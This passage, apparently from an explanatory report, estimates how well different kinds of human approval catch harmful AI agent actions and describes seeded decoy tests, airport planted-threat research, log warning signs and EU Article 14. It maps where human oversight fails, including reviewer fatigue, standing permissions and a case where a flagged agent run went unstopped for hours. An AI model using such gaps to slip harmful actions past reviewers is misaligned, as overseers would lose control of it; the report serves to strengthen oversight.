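| Notice an hour before | 1 / 12 / 25% | 1 / 12 / 25% | 1 / 12 / 25% | 1.7 hours |
| Post-hoc sign-off | 0% | 8 / 17 / 31% | 5 / 10 / 19% | 2.7 hours |
| Notice after the action | 0% | 2 / 5 / 10% | 1 / 3 / 6% | 2.5 hours |
| Sampled review | 0% | 0.9 / 2.5 / 14% | 0.5 / 1.5 / 8% | 28 hours |

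The ranking depends on whether the harm is reversible. Only pre-approval and advance notice can catch the four irreversible actions. For the six reversible ones, sign-off comes close to pre-approval in the middle estimate and beats it in the low estimate, 8% to 5%, because someone who has turned off the prompts can still inspect the finished work. A company whose agent can't do anything irreversible could therefore reasonably rely on sign-off.

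The four kinds seem to differ mostly in what they show a person and when. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, which found that the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than it affected users' ability to correct those actions.

### What a catch costs, and what moves the estimates

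The times are based on 16 seconds for each prompt or notice the engineer reads, about four minutes to sign off each of 40 tasks, and five minutes for each sampled action. The 16 seconds is the median for a conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The times exclude repairing the damage and the hours the agent spends waiting. Sampling takes a lot of the engineer's time per catch because she reads so many harmless actions, but this falls to about five hours if she mostly reads risky ones.

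Reading more carefully need not take much more time per catch. Hossain and colleagues' participants took a median of 33 seconds with the display that spelled out the consequence, and refused 76% of unsafe requests instead of 45%. At those rates, 1,000 prompts would take the engineer nine hours instead of four and a half, but each catch would still take about an hour. She might not keep it up, because participants rated the fuller display considerably more demanding.

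For pre-approval, the estimate depends most on the share of problems that reviewers notice. Replacing the testers' rate with that of Yan's participants more than quadruples the result, while going from the worst coverage to full coverage multiplies it by 2.6. Sign-off also depends mostly on noticing. The 54% in the high estimate may be optimistic, given the results of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). In that study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of failure. Those who missed these faults were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it.

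Sampled review depends most on which actions the engineer reads, and a notice sent in advance depends most on the length of the pause. For a notice sent afterwards, the share that people read is as uncertain as the share they recognise. Given sampling error alone, the one-sixth borrowed from the clinical trial could be anywhere from about an eleventh to a third. It may also be too high for many agent users, because 40.2% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

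The estimates for every approval that comes after the action are optimistic because they assume that the engineer undoes all the reversible harm she recognises. If half of that harm becomes permanent before she acts, the estimates halve. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research, describe such a delay at OpenAI in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Automated monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run.

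### Measuring the catch rate with seeded tests

The company can replace most of these inputs with its own. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a seeded test, but of hired testers. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies test their real reviewers the same way, and report that none has yet published such a test. They point to clinical laboratories in the United States, which must process test samples mixed in with those of real patients. The regulator knows the correct results for the test samples, but the laboratory doesn't.

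The simplest test copies Anthropic's method and changes only the text of a prompt. This measures whether the engineer notices a dangerous request, but not whether she would have received it. To measure both, the company has to plant a dangerous action and see whether it triggers a prompt that she refuses. It could fill a decoy database with invented records and have a test agent, running under the usual settings, try to delete it. Suppose the agent makes 40 attempts, 28 of them trigger a prompt, and the engineer refuses seven. Coverage is 70%, she notices 25% of the dangerous requests she receives, and the catch rate is 17.5% of all 40 attempts.

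Decoys work for the other kinds of approval too. For sign-off, the company can include a decoy deletion in a finished task and see whether the engineer restores the data before the storage system discards it. For a notification, the company can record whether she objects in time. For sampled review, a 5% random sample would include only one planted action in 20, so it is quicker to put the planted actions straight into her sample and calculate coverage from the sampling rule. Someone should tell her after each response that the item was a test, or she may spend an hour investigating an unimportant database.

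If reviewers catch 14 of 100 planted items, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is about 9% to 22%. Catching 3 of 20 gives 5% to 36%, and 56 of 400 gives 11% to 18%. These intervals are valid only if the results are independent, so they are too narrow if all the results come from a few reviewers whose catch rates differ a lot.

Even a small test can expose a bad approval process. Suppose the company assumes its engineer catches 90% of harmful requests, and she misses six of 20 planted ones. A reviewer who caught 90% would miss six or more only about 1% of the time. Confirming the assumption takes a larger test, because she would have to catch 29 planted requests in a row before the company could be 95% confident that her rate was at least 90%.

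Reviewers shouldn't be able to guess which requests are tests. The company can take real requests from its logs, change one fact in each, such as an email's recipient or a database's name, and insert each one only once, at a random time. It should plant harmless requests made the same way, which also shows how often reviewers refuse needlessly. To check whether the planted requests look artificial, the company can ask a few reviewers to pick them out of a mixed pile.

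The planted requests should also vary in how hard they are to recognise. With Hossain and colleagues' best display, participants approved 7 of 40 unsafe requests (18%) when the violation was visible in the request itself, and 22 of 80 (28%) when it depended on earlier steps. The groups are small, but a test with only obvious dangers would probably overstate the catch rate.

The test itself can make people more attentive. Ten planted requests a week would double the share of harmful-looking requests from 1% to about 2%. In the signal detection model, an engineer with a *d′* of 2 who tries to minimize errors would then catch 17% of harmful-looking requests instead of 10%. People may also take more care when they suspect a test, which is why Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection. The company can partly solve this problem by running the test permanently, so that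 the engineer always works under the conditions in which it measured her.

### What airports learned from planted threats

Airports have run such tests for decades. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. If the security officer presses a button to report the item, the system immediately reveals that the image was planted.

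*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted-image events from 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who scored higher on planted images also did better in the covert tests, with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item for each standard deviation in score. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. A company can therefore use scores from planted items to compare reviewers or follow a trend, but it shouldn't take a score of 90% to mean that reviewers catch 90% of real harm.

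Telling individuals apart takes many planted items. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects ability rather than luck. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about a person's job require at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. At ten planted requests a week, the engineer would need five months to see that many. Engineers may differ from one another more than trained security officers do, in which case fewer requests would be enough.

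The test also became less informative over time. In the first half-year, 93 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, but by the eighth it took 189. Officers found so many of the images that their scores bunched near the top. They may have become more skilled, or come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

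Planted images don't have to be perfect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 officers examine scans containing planted images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat looked artificial, for example because it lay at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. These threats were easier to spot, but removing the flaws would have raised the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The flaws were much rarer in packed bags than among loose items in a tray. Similarly, a planted deletion may stand out less among an agent's other file operations than on its own.

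Planted threats can also give false reassurance. When an officer reports something suspicious and the system replies that it planted nothing, the officer may conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, an engineer who learns that a request she refused was not a test could conclude that it is safe when the agent asks again. Buser and colleagues therefore see planted images as an addition to covert tests, which remind officers that some threats are real.

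The European Union requires extra training for officers who score below a set threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. For people who oversee agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed item more gently, with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this is still workplace surveillance, and that people may start working for the score instead of its purpose. An engineer who fears for her score could refuse every request that looks odd, but the planted harmless requests would reveal that she was doing so.

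### Warning signs in ordinary logs

Seeded tests take effort, while most companies already log their approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. These and other signs can reveal that an approval process is failing, but none can show that it works.

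| Sign in the log | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken per decision | Someone who approves a long command within two seconds hasn't read it | Whether a slow reviewer was reading or away from her desk |
| Refusals by hour, or by prompts already answered | A steady fall suggests fatigue | Whether the refusals were right, or whether the riskier work came earlier in the day |
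| Growth of standing permissions | Fewer actions reach a person | How many of the exempted actions are harmful |
| Files and details opened before approval | A reviewer who never opens a script can't know what it does | Whether a reviewer who opened it understood it |
| Disagreement with the agent over several months | A fall may mean that reviewers have given up checking | Whether the agent has simply improved |
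| Time from a warning to a stopped action | Whether people act fast enough to prevent lasting damage | Anything about harm that raised no warning |
| Approved actions that someone later reversed | Each one that was harmful is a definite miss | Harm that nobody has found |

Standing permissions are the easiest of these to interpret, because a broad new rule certainly reduces coverage, whatever the reviewer was thinking. A company should therefore check its settings regularly, not only when it sets up an agent.

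Hourly totals can hide a faster decline. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which officers with a high workload became worse at detecting planted images after ten minutes. The company would do better to count prompts since the engineer's last break. It will also need several weeks of data, because someone who refuses 3% of 200 daily prompts refuses only six a day.

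### What "a human approved it" can support

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses that can make a system high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants could therefore fall under the article, while one that restarts an ordinary company's servers may not.

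As of December 2026, the article doesn't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under it only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

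The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight has to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
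- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it halts safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

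Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require a person to approve each action. A log entry showing that the engineer clicked "approve" is good evidence that the system gave her a chance to intervene, but weak evidence of effective oversight, because the entry would look the same if she had understood nothing. Evidence that bears more directly on the article's requirements includes what the prompt told her, how many other prompts she answered that day, whether the stop button works and how she did in seeded tests. Nobody yet knows how much of this evidence regulators will ask for.

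A safety argument, a reasoned case that a system is safe enough to use, needs the same kind of evidence. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control and says that when it happens, how well it works and how it fails all need to be evaluated directly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and quickly they intervene, how much mental effort it takes and whether they recover from the damage.

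"A human approved it" can support the claim that a named person with the right authority had the opportunity to refuse. To claim that approval reduces risk, the company needs a measured result and the conditions under which it holds. For example, it might report that the owner of its databases, who answers about five deletion requests a week, refused 27 of 30 planted deletions. That is 90%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 97%. A cautious company would use 74% and claim that her review cuts the risk from such deletions by a factor of about four, rather than the factor of ten that 90% implies. Even that may overstate the reduction, since people tend to find planted dangers more often than real ones.
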